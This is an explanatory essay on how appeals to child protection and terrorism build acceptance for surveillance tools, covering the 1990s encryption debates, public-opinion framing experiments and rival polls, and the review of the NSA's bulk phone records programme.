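# How child protection and counter-terrorism cases win acceptance for surveillance technology and AI

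## What is a flagship use case, and why do surveillance tools have one?

Police forces and intelligence agencies use many tools to identify people, follow their movements and read their communications. The people who make or want such tools tend to justify them by citing a few crimes that nearly everyone wants stopped, above all terrorism and the sexual abuse of children. They were already doing so in July 1997, when FBI director Louis Freeh asked the US Senate Judiciary Committee to back "key recovery", under which a third party would hold a spare key to people's encrypted (scrambled) messages and files so that investigators with legal authority could read them. To show the need for it, Freeh (1997), in *Encryption*, cited the spy Aldrich Ames, a terrorist who plotted to blow up eleven airliners, a suspect in a child pornography case, and a major drug trafficker.

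Two months later a Senate subcommittee heard from Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and William Baugh of the defence contractor SAIC, who had asked investigators which cases encryption had spoiled. In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) reported only a few, and the ones they specified were two thefts of intellectual property and a counterfeiting case. These were not the crimes Freeh had described in his speech. They had also looked at Ames and the airliner plot, and in both cases the authorities had found a way past the encryption. Their survey was informal and left out classified national security work, so it cannot show that encryption never protected a terrorist.

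A flagship use case is the sympathetic purpose that a seller or agency puts first when arguing for a tool with many possible uses. Terrorism and child abuse were the flagship use cases for key recovery. The term applies whether the argument appears in a company's brochure or a police chief's testimony, and whether or not the tool serves the purpose well.

Surveillance tools have a flagship use case because they have many possible uses, unlike a burglar alarm, which does one thing. The tools discussed here are surveillance-capable, meaning that they can identify people, track them or read their communications, whatever the buyer bought them for. A face search works the same way whatever the reason for the search, whether the photo shows an abused child or a protester. Whoever presents the tool therefore has to choose which search to show, and will naturally choose the one for the child. An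 honest seller would do the same, since any demonstration needs an example and a rescue is a good one. Secrecy probably strengthens this tendency, because police can talk about a rescue once the trial is over but have little reason to publicise the searches that led nowhere.

### Five kinds of tool

A facial recognition search compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of faces to get candidate names. *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (Leslie, 2020) explains that a computer processes a photo as a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. Engineers train a program on huge sets of labelled pictures until its first layers pick out edges and dots, later layers pick out noses and eyes, and still later layers pick out whole facial structures. The program can then estimate whether two photos show the same face, or whether one face matches any in a large pool. The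 investigator gets a list of people who resemble the one in the photo, and someone still has to check it. Leslie notes that defenders of the technology point to border security, everyday convenience and searches for missing children.

Spyware is software that an attacker secretly installs on a phone to read its contents, use its microphone and camera, and track its location. It usually gets in through a security flaw, sometimes without the owner doing anything. Because it runs on the phone itself, it can read messages even if they are encrypted between sender and recipient.

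Phone extraction, often called phone cracking, means unlocking a seized phone and copying its data. An examiner connects the phone to a device that guesses the passcode or exploits a security flaw. The examiner then searches the copy. The police may want one conversation about one offence, but the copy can hold years of photos, messages and location records, many of them involving other people.

Message scanning is the automatic checking of private messages or files for illegal or dangerous content. The simplest kind computes a digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Another kind uses a trained model to classify new images or text. It can catch material nobody has catalogued, but its results are estimates. Fingerprint matching works with any list of fingerprints, so the system can be made to look for different material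 by changing the list.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as databases, search and messaging. Given a name and a request for background, an agent can query one database, use the result to choose the next query, and write up what it found. Human analysts could already do each of these steps, but agents make it practical to repeat them for thousands of names.

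### The Four Horsemen

During the encryption disputes of the 1990s, opponents of surveillance called this style of argument the "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse", after the four riders of the biblical Apocalypse. The horsemen are the criminals whom officials cite when arguing against private encryption. The usual account is that the engineer Timothy May coined the phrase in 1988, with child pornographers, terrorists and drug dealers as the horsemen.

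The date is doubtful, because May's well-known text of that year, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), does not contain the phrase and has a different list of villains. May predicted that the state would try to slow the spread of encryption by citing national security, "drug dealers and tax evaders", and fears that society would fall apart, but did not mention child abusers. May also conceded that many of these concerns "will be valid", a point that later users of the phrase tended to leave out. May looked forward to anonymous electronic markets and expected criminals to be active in them.

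According to the magazine Reason, May and two friends came up with the idea for the Cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people who wanted to spread encryption, in 1992. The full phrase appears in the enormous set of questions and answers that May compiled for the forum two years later, which names the four as terrorists, paedophiles, drug dealers and money launderers. Other versions were circulating by then. In Barlow (1993), a column by the digital rights campaigner John Perry Barlow, they are the "Four Horsemen of Fear", and the fourth is hostile foreign powers. In a speech of March 1994 by the novelist Bruce Sterling, preserved in an archive of predictions at Elon University, the fourth is the Mafia. All three versions include drug dealers, terrorists and people who abuse children.

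Barlow criticised the Clipper chip, a government-designed device that would scramble phone calls but leave a way to unscramble them. The manufacturer would split each chip's key in two and give the halves to two trusted "escrow agents". An agency with lawful authority could collect both halves and listen. Barlow admitted that he found the idea plausible at first, and he could imagine people whose traffic the authorities ought to see. But the scheme was voluntary, and the acting head of the federal standards agency, who claimed to have designed the chip's basic specifications, had said that anyone who used Clipper for organised crime would be "dumb". The flagship targets were therefore the people least likely to buy the product, and Barlow suspected that a compulsory version would follow.

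Some of Barlow's other arguments were weaker. He played down terrorism by counting the few Americans it had killed that year, but one year's deaths are a poor measure of the danger when attacks are rare and large. He also claimed he could not picture an organised ring of child molesters. Freeh could point to two cases where court-approved surveillance had worked. In one, agents listened to a group that planned to bomb the United Nations building and two New York tunnels, and moved in while its members were mixing the explosives. In the other, surveillance stopped two men who meant to kidnap, molest and kill a boy.

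By 1995 the phrase had become common enough on the Cypherpunks list for a newcomer to ask what it meant. The reply, Adam (1995), in *The Four Horsemen*, set out a recipe in four steps:

1. Pick a thing you want to stop but have no good reason to stop.
2. Pick a fear that many people share, such as terrorists or paedophiles.
3. Tell the press that these people use the thing, whether or not they use it more than payphones or the post.
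4. Announce that the only remedy is to ban it, regulate it heavily or make all of it open to tapping.

The third step's comparison of the new technology with older ones that criminals also use is a fair test. The first step assumes its conclusion, that the official has no honest reasons, and Freeh plainly had some.

People argued both for and against online anonymity on grounds of child safety. May's compilation, the *CP FAQ*, quotes Walter Mossberg, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who wanted online services to end or sharply limit anonymity because children were stumbling into sexual conversations. It also includes a reply from Eli Brandt, who asked whether parents wanted their child's name, address and phone number in front of every paedophile online. *Revisiting the Four Horsemen of the Infopocalypse* (Carey and Burkell, 2007) found that Canadian newspapers likewise treated anonymity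 as a cause of both good and bad social results.

Neither camp had counted the cases in which encryption had hindered investigators. The journalist Simson Garfinkel reported that the Clinton administration cited organised crime, terrorists and child pornographers but had been unwilling to list specific cases. According to Garfinkel (1997), in *Encryption expert revises views*, Denning had been one of the administration's main academic supporters, and people expected the study with Baugh to call for tighter controls. Instead, the study collected more than twenty incidents, and in most of them investigators had got the key from the suspect, cracked the code or used other evidence. Denning stopped advocating controls and told Garfinkel, "I don't have a position about what we should do."

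That change of mind did not vindicate the people who joked about horsemen, because Denning and Baugh still told the Senate that the threat "must not be brushed aside" and expected the number of cases involving encryption to grow by 50 to 100 per cent a year. They also repeated a senator's account of an eleven-year-old boy who had killed himself after being molested. The police believed the boy's electronic organiser might identify the man, but they could not decrypt it, and the investigation had been stalled for more than a year and a half. An official may cite a case like that sincerely, but a senator cannot tell from it alone how often key recovery would help or what else it would do.

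### What one case can establish

Someone who points to a flagship case may be claiming that the case happened, that it is typical of how people use the tool, or that it justifies the whole system. Listeners who accept one of these claims easily accept the next, although each needs different evidence.

Court records or careful reporting can usually establish whether the case happened. The airliner plot was real, and a laptop seized in Manila held encrypted files about it. Critics who treat every such story as invented are often wrong, and they lose credibility as a result.

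A flagship case's share of use shows how typical it is. This is the fraction of all recorded uses of a tool that serve the flagship purpose. If a police force runs 1,000 face searches and 20 of them are for missing or abused children, the share of use is 2 per cent. A tool with a low share can still be valuable, because one rescued child may matter more than hundreds of solved thefts. But anyone who judges the tool in this example by a rescue has not considered the other 98 per cent of its uses. The FBI's forensic team estimated that it encountered encryption in 5 or 6 per cent of about 2,000 computer examinations in 1996, and Denning and Baugh found that most of the investigations they heard about went ahead despite encryption.

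The hardest of the three questions is whether the case justifies the system. Answering it starts with the counterfactual benefit, which is the good result obtained with the tool minus what investigators would have obtained without it. If a police force finds ten missing children with face searches and would have found eight of them just as fast by other means, the counterfactual benefit is two children. The benefit can also depend on the goal, as in the airliner plot. Investigators got into the files, but Denning and Baugh judged that the plotter, Ramzi Yousef, could have been convicted on unencrypted evidence. Reading the files therefore added little to the conviction, though it might have helped a great deal in stopping an attack in time, because breaking encryption sometimes took months or years. Denning and Baugh wanted agencies to record whether they broke the encryption, whether the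 investigation succeeded anyway, and how much money and time it took.

Surveillance systems also produce false positives, which are innocent people, images or messages flagged by mistake, such as a father's photo of his child in the bath that a scanner reports as abuse. The share of flags that are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the thing searched for is among everything searched. Suppose that 10 messages in a million contain abuse material, and that a scanner catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand. It will flag about 1,010 messages, of which about 1,000 will be innocent. If the same scanner were run only on the phones of people already under suspicion for good reason, a much smaller share of its flags would be wrong, because the base rate there is much higher. Success on suspects' phones is therefore weak evidence of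 how well the tool would work on everyone's.

Finally, a tool or dataset approved for one purpose can later be used for others, which is called function creep. For example, a face database set up to find missing children might later be used to identify shoplifters. The new use may be defensible, but it needs its own argument, because finding missing children was a reason only for the original use.

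## Does mentioning children or terrorists make people accept surveillance?

Mentioning terrorism makes people more willing to accept surveillance, though usually not by enough to make an unpopular measure popular. The effect of mentioning children is less certain, because nobody seems to have tested it separately. The best evidence comes from framing experiments, in which researchers randomly divide people into groups, describe the same measure to each group in different words, and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the wording.

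### Terrorism

In Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), describing government data collection as "part of anti-terrorism efforts" raised support for it by 9 percentage points, and saying it had court approval raised support by 12. Interviewers telephoned 2,002 American adults in July 2013, a month after leaked documents had revealed the US government's phone and internet surveillance, and asked whether they would favour or oppose a data collection programme. Descriptions of the programme varied in whether they mentioned terrorism, whether they mentioned court approval, whether the programme covered phone calls or emails, and whether it collected their content or only metadata, such as dates, times and phone numbers.

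In Pew's experiment, support was highest, at 41 per cent, when the programme was described as collecting only metadata, with court approval, to fight terrorism. It was lowest, at 16 per cent, when the description said the programme collected content and mentioned neither courts nor terrorism. Under every wording, more people opposed the programme than favoured it. Yet in a separate Pew survey from the same period, 50 per cent approved of the government's data collection "as part of anti-terrorism efforts" and 44 per cent disapproved. Pew attributes the difference to the experiment asking about something the government might do, while the survey asked about something it was already doing. If that is right, an agency can gain more public support by starting a programme before explaining it.

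In 2019 political scientists ran a more elaborate experiment in Germany, France, Spain and the UK. Participants read that government politicians wanted stricter surveillance laws, including a system that would combine data from communications, video cameras and facial recognition. Some also read how many terrorist attacks their country had suffered in the previous three years and how many people had died (four attacks and 15 deaths for Germany).

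This reminder raised support by 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), depending on the country. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of public opinion to a position more favourable than that of roughly 60 to 68 per cent of people. But the reminder consisted of facts, and someone who wants more surveillance after learning about four attacks may be reasoning sensibly. When participants read that independent specialists had found the data "by no means secure", support fell by 0.19 to 0.37 standard deviations, which would cancel much of the reminder's effect.

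The same experiment varied what people were told about who would be watched. Saying that the measures would affect "only potential criminals" raised support by 0.21 to 0.36 standard deviations. Support barely changed when people were told that the measures would affect all citizens, compared with when they were told nothing about who was covered.

Telling people that everyone would be watched did not lower support, but assuring them that only potential criminals would be watched raised it. Most people had probably already assumed that such a system would cover everyone, and liked it better when they heard that it would not. They may also have read "all citizens" and still not imagined the police taking an interest in them, and the support scores alone cannot rule this out. Either way, a flagship use case may win support partly by giving the same assurance as "only potential criminals", because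 a story about catching a terrorist suggests that the tool is aimed at terrorists, even if it has to search everyone to find one.

The security argument does not work everywhere. In a 2016 survey of more than 22,000 people in 29 countries, one question asked whether the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged online. Another, which mentioned national security, asked about collecting information on anyone in the country without their knowledge. People in liberal democracies were clearly more accepting in response to the second question, but people in the more autocratic countries were less accepting. People there may have learned to distrust the phrase "national security". However, the mention of security may not explain these differences, because everyone answered both questions in the same order and the questions described different kinds of surveillance.

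Even a vague purpose seems to make people more accepting of surveillance. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, describe a study in which Seng and colleagues showed 314 people 35 situations involving facial recognition. Two of these involved tracking people at a public event, but only one gave a reason, "public safety and law enforcement". Participants found that version more useful and felt more comfortable with it, although it mentioned no terrorists or victims.

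### Children

*Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use* (Geierhaas, Otto and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring the effect of mentioning child protection. The researchers asked 1,062 Germans whether they would approve of scanning software for fighting each of five crimes. The software would search the pictures or text messages on their own devices or in their cloud storage, and would lead to an investigation if it found something suspicious. On average, 65.2 per cent approved for child abuse, 61.2 per cent for terrorism, 50.7 per cent for drug trafficking, 38.0 per cent for tax evasion and 33.3 per cent for drug use.

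Changing only the crime moved support for the same software by up to 32 percentage points. The difference in Pew's experiment was 9 points, but the two results are not comparable. The German respondents saw all five crimes together, which invites people to rank them, whereas each person in Pew's experiment heard only one description. Support for using the software against child abuse was only 4 points higher than for using it against terrorism.

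The German study randomly assigned people to three groups before asking its questions. One group read that supporters of the software say it can solve or prevent "serious crimes such as child abuse or terrorism". Another read critics' warnings about mass surveillance, abuse of the system and innocent people coming under suspicion, and the third read neither message. The groups gave approving answers 50, 48 and 51 per cent of the time respectively, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers had made both messages stronger after an earlier version of the survey, with 1,014 people, also found no effect.

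Mentioning children may still make a difference. Everyone in the study, including the group that read neither message, later answered questions that named child abuse and terrorism. The supporters' message also mentioned both crimes, so the study could not measure the effect of either one alone.

To test this properly, researchers would describe the same tool to two randomly assigned groups and tell only one of them that its purpose was to protect children. No published experiment appears to have done this. The gap is less surprising given how few studies in neighbouring fields use experiments. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that only 12.4 per cent used survey experiments. *Public Opinion on Government Surveillance of Smartphones* (Albert) describes an experiment planned for January 2025 with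 1,000 participants in Germany, but it compares terrorism with crime in general and does not mention children.

A flagship case is often about one child, and psychologists have studied whether that affects charitable giving. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people would send money for an operation to prolong one little girl's life, but would hardly react to a shortage of hospital funds that would cause a few more deaths. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to do more for a specific person than for a number of unknown people. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people to fill in a survey and invited them to give some of the money to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave about twice as much as those who read statistics about hunger in Africa. Those who read both gave much less than those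 who read about Rokia alone.

The effect may be weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2023 Maier and colleagues repeated the study with hypothetical donations and found no evidence of it. The effect also may not carry over from charity to surveillance, because a donor gives up only a few dollars, while someone who supports a surveillance system accepts a risk to their own privacy and other people's. None of the surveillance experiments described above compared a named victim with a statistic, so the idea that one child's story wins more support for surveillance than figures do is plausible but untested.

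### Polls by the industry

In 2020 NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, published a poll of 1,018 Americans about uses of facial recognition. Support was 78 per cent for locating a kidnapped child, 76 per cent for locating terrorists during an attack, and 74 per cent for finding a missing elderly person with dementia, but only 39 per cent for checking whether people were wearing face masks. The poll had no questions about identifying protesters, shoplifters or people in the country illegally, so it is a better guide to support for the most appealing uses than to support for the technology as a whole.

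NetChoice published a poll result that did not help its case. After answering questions about kidnapped children and terrorist attacks, respondents were asked how a ban on facial recognition would affect the police's ability to protect the public. Thirty-five per cent said it would make the police less capable, 32 per cent said more capable and 33 per cent said it would make no difference. Many evidently liked the idea of using facial recognition to find a child but did not believe that the police needed it. Some may also have been answering yes out of habit, since 45 per cent agreed that facial recognition should be used as the only basis for a criminal investigation.

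SIA (2020), a poll for the Security Industry Association, tested ten arguments for facial recognition, asking after each one whether it made people more supportive. The highest share, 62 per cent, said yes to the argument that the technology could alert schools when sex offenders or other banned people arrived. The lowest, 37 per cent, said yes to an argument about American leadership in AI. Clearing innocent people of crimes got 59 per cent, slightly more than the 56 per cent for an argument about saving "children and women from sexual predators", catching fraudsters and solving murders.

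The child protection argument did well, but others came close. The poll is weak evidence about persuasion because people are not good at judging what has changed their minds, and someone who already liked facial recognition could easily answer "more supportive" every time. The school argument also promised that the system would not track students or staff, which may have been part of its appeal.

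Support is lower when pollsters ask about facial recognition without giving a purpose. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) put general support among registered US voters at 48 per cent in August 2025, up from 42 per cent in 2019. Majorities approved of police and national security agencies using it, but only 37 per cent approved of social media companies doing so.

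People can believe that a surveillance technology improves security and still not want it. *Facial Recognition* (Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the UK and the US in 2019. Among the Americans, 64 per cent expected facial recognition to increase security, but only 35 per cent accepted its use in public and 38 per cent opposed it. *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing* (Miethe, Dudinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found in a national US sample that beliefs about safety and worries about privacy both influenced support. The effect of privacy worries depended on the kind of policing and on how much people trusted the police.

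### Rival polls on scanning messages

Polls in the dispute over a proposed EU law on scanning private messages for child abuse have had opposite results. Supporters of scanning can cite the European Commission's *Protection of children against online sexual abuse* (2023), a survey of 26,270 people in all 27 member states. They can also cite a 2023 survey of more than 25,000 adults by the British charity NSPCC and ECPAT International, a network of groups that fight the sexual exploitation of children. Opponents can cite *Poll*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, a former Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, about a YouGov survey of 10,265 people in ten EU countries. They can also cite *Poll* (2023) by EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, about a survey of teenagers in 13 EU countries.

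| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Services detecting abuse material and grooming in encrypted messages, where a platform poses a significant risk | 83% in favour |
| ECPAT International | Giving up some online privacy if it helps to protect children | 71% willing |
| Patrick Breyer | Searching people's own private messages without suspicion, after a warning about false positives (as Breyer describes the question) | 72% against |
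| EDRi | Being politically active or exploring one's sexuality if the authorities could monitor messages to look for child abuse | 80% of teenagers would be uncomfortable |

The Commission began its questionnaire by telling respondents that the police use reports from online services to "stop ongoing abuse, rescue children and bring perpetrators to justice". It then asked whether detecting child abuse was more important than online privacy. Sixty per cent said it was, most of the others said the two were equally important, and 2 per cent put privacy first. The Commission also asked whether people agreed that the exchange of abuse images "should be left undetected". It warned respondents that detection would become illegal if the EU did not agree on the proposed law in time, and then asked them about the law.

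Some of the wording was fair. The questionnaire said that detection tools may interfere with privacy and explained what end-to-end encryption does. But it never mentioned that scanners can make mistakes, or that scanning a platform means checking the messages of people nobody suspects. In Patrick Breyer's *Manipulative EU opinion poll no justification for indiscriminate chat control*, Martin Höpner of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies calls the poll's questions "sunshine questions", meaning ones that naturally produce answers useful to the Commission.

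The opponents' polls have the same fault in the opposite direction. EDRi's question mentions politics and sexuality, which teenagers have good reason to keep private, and refers to authorities monitoring their communications, which suggests that officials would read them. Teenagers were asked how they would feel, not whether the scanning would be worth it. The European Conservative reports that members of the European Pirate Party helped commission the survey, and that about two thirds of the teenagers also rejected scanning when asked about it directly.

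Geierhaas and colleagues, who ran the German study, were not campaigning for either side, although they were open about their own worries over surveillance. They found 65.2 per cent approval for scanning against child abuse, almost the same as the 65 per cent that an earlier ECPAT survey found among Germans, even when the scanning included their own messages. Majority support for scanning to protect children, at least in Germany, is therefore probably not just the product of a loaded question.

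Breyer explains the 72 per cent by saying that people turn against scanning once they know about false positives. The German experiment gives little support to that, because the group that read about innocent people coming under suspicion was hardly less favourable than the others. But the warning contained no numbers, and a figure such as the share of reports that are wrong might have had more effect. Of the Germans who approved of scanning in at least one case, 54.6 per cent were still worried, or somewhat worried, about misuse.

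CEDMO's *Chat Control 2.0* (2026) reported on a survey in nine European countries in January and February 2026, in which six in ten people believed the law would improve online safety. This may overstate support for the law, because people can expect a measure to work without wanting it. For example, more Americans expected facial recognition to increase security than accepted its use in public.

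### The lost dog

A sympathetic case can also put people off surveillance. During the Super Bowl on 8 February 2026, Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, advertised Search Party, a feature that uses AI to look for a missing dog through the cameras of participating homes. The 30-second advertisement showed cameras tracking a family's lost dog through a neighbourhood until it was found. It drew a backlash, according to Techdirt's *Ring’s Super Bowl Ad Generates So Much Backlash* (2026).

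Many viewers found this sinister. Fortune's *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm* (2026) reports that people on social media asked whether Ring would use the feature to track humans, and some said they would turn it off. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted that Ring already sold a face recognition feature called Familiar Faces and could combine it with neighbourhood searches. Senator Edward Markey urged Amazon to drop Familiar Faces and said the reaction confirmed that the public opposed Ring's monitoring.

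On 12 February Ring announced the end of a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which runs number plate cameras for police forces. The partnership would have let Ring owners share footage in response to police requests, and was unrelated to Search Party. KFYR's *Amazon's Ring Cancels Partnership Amid Backlash From Super Bowl Ad* (2026) quotes Ring's explanation that the work would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Given the timing, the backlash probably played a part, but neither company said so. Several cities later suspended or ended their own contracts with Flock, which Fortune (2026) linked to growing public feeling after the advertisement. Flock was already facing protests over immigration enforcement, so the advertisement was at most one of the causes.

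Ring's mistake may have been to show how the search worked. A story about a rescued child usually leaves out everyone else the system had to check, but this advertisement showed a whole street of cameras looking for one dog, and viewers could easily imagine them looking for a person. Or viewers may have thought a lost dog was too small a reason to use so many cameras, and might have been more willing to accept the search if it had been for a kidnapped child.

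## Did collecting everyone's phone records stop terrorist attacks?

The US government collected records of most Americans' phone calls for more than a decade, but the programme is not known to have stopped any terrorist attack. Officials had defended it by citing 54 disrupted plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency with access to the secret files, later examined the success stories one at a time and published its findings in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). No more than three of the Board's five members could belong to the same party, and two members dissented from the report's main conclusions.

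### What the NSA collected

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting phone records in bulk in late 2001, on President George W. Bush's orders after the September 11 attacks. In 2006 the programme moved under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. A secret court ordered phone companies to hand over their new records daily, and renewed the orders about every 90 days. Each record gave the phone numbers involved and the date, time and length of the call, but not the callers' names or what they said. The NSA kept the records for five years. The government confirmed the programme only after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it in June 2013.

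Nobody ever looked at the vast majority of the phone records in the database. Analysts had to start each search from a "seed", usually a phone number, and one of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable grounds for linking it to a terrorist group. The software then returned every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. In the board's example, each number has 75 new contacts, so the second step reaches 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000. With 300 seeds a year, roughly what the NSA used in 2012, the results would cover over 120 million numbers. The true figure was probably lower, because people have contacts in common, which the example ignores.

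The restriction to terrorism also applied only to the first search. From late 2012 the court let the NSA run all its approved seeds automatically and put the results in a separate store. Analysts could search that store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, and could use numbers nobody had linked to terrorism. The court's orders did not require these later searches to be recorded in an audit log (a record of who searched, when, and for what stated reason), although other NSA rules may have.

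### The 54 plots

On 18 June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that the agency's programmes had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events around the world. He was defending both the phone records programme and a separate one, known as Section 702, that collects the emails and other messages of foreigners abroad. In July the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, told the House that the two programmes had stopped terrorist attacks 54 times.

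Officials narrowed the claim when asked for details. In a speech that June, Alexander said that 42 of the 54 cases were disrupted plots, that the other 12 involved people supporting terrorists, and that only 13 of the 54 had any connection to the United States. The NSA's deputy director, John Inglis, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that phone records had contributed to 12 of those 13. When asked how many would have gone undetected without the phone records, Inglis could offer only one that came close. In October, Alexander agreed with the committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy, that the 54 cases were not all plots and had not all been foiled.

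That left a list of 54 "events" in which one or both programmes had, in the intelligence agencies' words, "contributed to a success story". An agency could truthfully say that about a phone record even if the FBI already knew the information in it.

### What the board found in the files

For each of the 12 cases involving phone records, the board asked how the records had helped and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting the records of particular suspects. The agencies had picked these cases themselves, so the cases should have shown the programme at its best. The board sorted them by the kind of help the records gave, and counted some in more than one row.

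| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent US link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped to sort leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identified an unknown terrorism suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the US | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
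| Directly contributed to disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials most often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA uncovered it by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, after someone in the United States wrote to him urgently asking how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Zazi learned of the investigation, gave up the plan and flew home, and the FBI arrested him a week later. The phone records provided only one unknown number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about, Adis Medunjanin.

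Two other well-known cases were similar. By watching an extremist in Yemen, the NSA found the start of a plan to bomb the New York Stock Exchange. Investigators identified David Headley, who had helped to organise the 2008 Mumbai attacks, without using the phone records. In both cases, the NSA later searched its phone records and sent numbers to the FBI, which was also getting them by other means.

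The one arguable success was the case of Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia linked to the militant group al-Shabaab, and found that it was indirectly connected to a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated years earlier and dropped for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a jury convicted Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab, though nobody accused the four of planning an attack. The board thought the FBI might have found Moalin anyway, because the San Diego number had already come up in other open investigations.

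Even this case may have been weaker evidence for the phone records programme than it looked. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but held that the programme had broken the law. The judges, who had read the classified file, wrote that it did not support any impression given by officials' public statements that the phone records were important to the case.

A January 2014 study by Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, reached a similar result using public court records and news reports. It examined how investigations began into 225 people whom the US had charged with terrorism offences since the September 11 attacks. Bulk phone records had started at most 1.8 per cent of the investigations, and Section 702 surveillance 4.4 per cent. Most had started with informants, tips from relatives and the public, or other traditional methods. In more than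 a quarter of the cases, the public record did not show how the investigation began, and secret surveillance could account for some of those. But the board had access to the secret record and found only the Moalin case.

### The case for keeping the programme

Defenders of the programme thought that counting foiled plots was the wrong test. Ruling out an American link to a plot has some value, because agents can then spend their time looking for real accomplices instead of nonexistent ones. Elisebeth Collins Cook, one of the two dissenting members, argued that it was also useful to confirm other intelligence and give investigators "peace of mind". The board's majority accepted that peace of mind had some value, but doubted that learning a plot did not threaten the United States justified collecting the whole country's phone records.

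Rachel Brand, the other dissenter, argued that the programme could be worth having even if it had not yet caught anyone, because the records would matter most during the next large plot, when analysts might need to trace someone's contacts within minutes. Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance. The majority replied that it had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

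The insurance argument is stronger than that reply suggests, because a short record cannot rule out a rare benefit. If bulk records could be expected to stop a major attack once every 20 years, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance of seeing no success in the seven years that the board examined. But the board could still check whether the programme's special features (its speed, its five years of history and its extra steps outward) had made a difference when investigators used them. It found no case where these features had produced a concrete result that investigators could not have obtained without them.

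Both sides also argued over September 11. One of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know where they came from. Brand thought the programme could have been instrumental in preventing the attacks, and senior officials had said much the same. The majority pointed out that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that one number. The CIA also knew about Mihdhar but had failed to tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. The majority's reply is strong because a much narrower search would have been enough even in the defenders' best example.

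Cook asked how much privacy people really lost to the programme if investigators could get nearly everything it offered by other means. By Cook's figure, anyone had looked at the information of fewer than 0.0001 per cent of people, and the board had seen no sign of deliberate abuse. But the other methods collect the records of people whom investigators have some reason to look at, while this programme put everybody's records in a government database, where a later government might use them differently. Cook did agree that officials had so far failed to show that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. All five board members wanted immediate changes, and three wanted to end the programme.

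### The $100 million replacement

Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower one. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those within two steps of a suspect's number. The NSA still collected hundreds of millions of records a year. In 2018 it deleted what it had gathered because companies had sent records it had no right to receive, and it shut the system down early in 2019.

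The same oversight board examined the replacement in a report that the government declassified in 2020. According to the Washington Examiner's *NSA spent $100M on phone surveillance program*, the system cost $100 million and produced two leads that the FBI did not already have. One led to a significant investigation, and the FBI looked into a person on the other but took no further action. Nobody has said that the investigation stopped a bombing, which would easily have justified the cost.

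### Secret searches of homes

The phone records programme was mainly about terrorism, but another part of the Patriot Act, Section 213, had very little to do with it in practice. Section 213 wrote into federal law the delayed-notice warrant, often called "sneak and peek", which allows agents to search a home or office in secret and tell the occupant later.

The federal courts count requests for these warrants every year by type of crime. In the 2010 financial year they reported 3,970 requests, including requests to extend an earlier delay, and 37 of them concerned terrorism. By 2013 the total had nearly tripled to 11,129, and drug investigations, with 9,401 requests that year, accounted for most of the increase. Terrorism, the main justification for these warrants, accounted for 51 requests in 2013, or about half of one per cent.

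Congress had never limited the power to terrorism, so this was not function creep in the usual sense. Some courts had allowed secret searches in drug cases long before 2001. At a hearing in 2009, Senator Russ Feingold raised how rarely the power was used in terrorism cases. David Kris of the Justice Department replied that it was meant for ordinary criminal cases, so its use in drug cases was no surprise. Kris was right about the text of the law, but Congress had passed it six weeks after September 11, in an act whose full title described it as providing tools to "Intercept and Obstruct Terrorism". Voters could hardly have guessed that fewer than one search in a hundred would involve a terrorist.

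### Europe's stored phone records

The European Union tried something similar, but left the records with the companies. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, it adopted a directive in 2006 that made phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The police could use them against "serious crime", which each country defined for itself.

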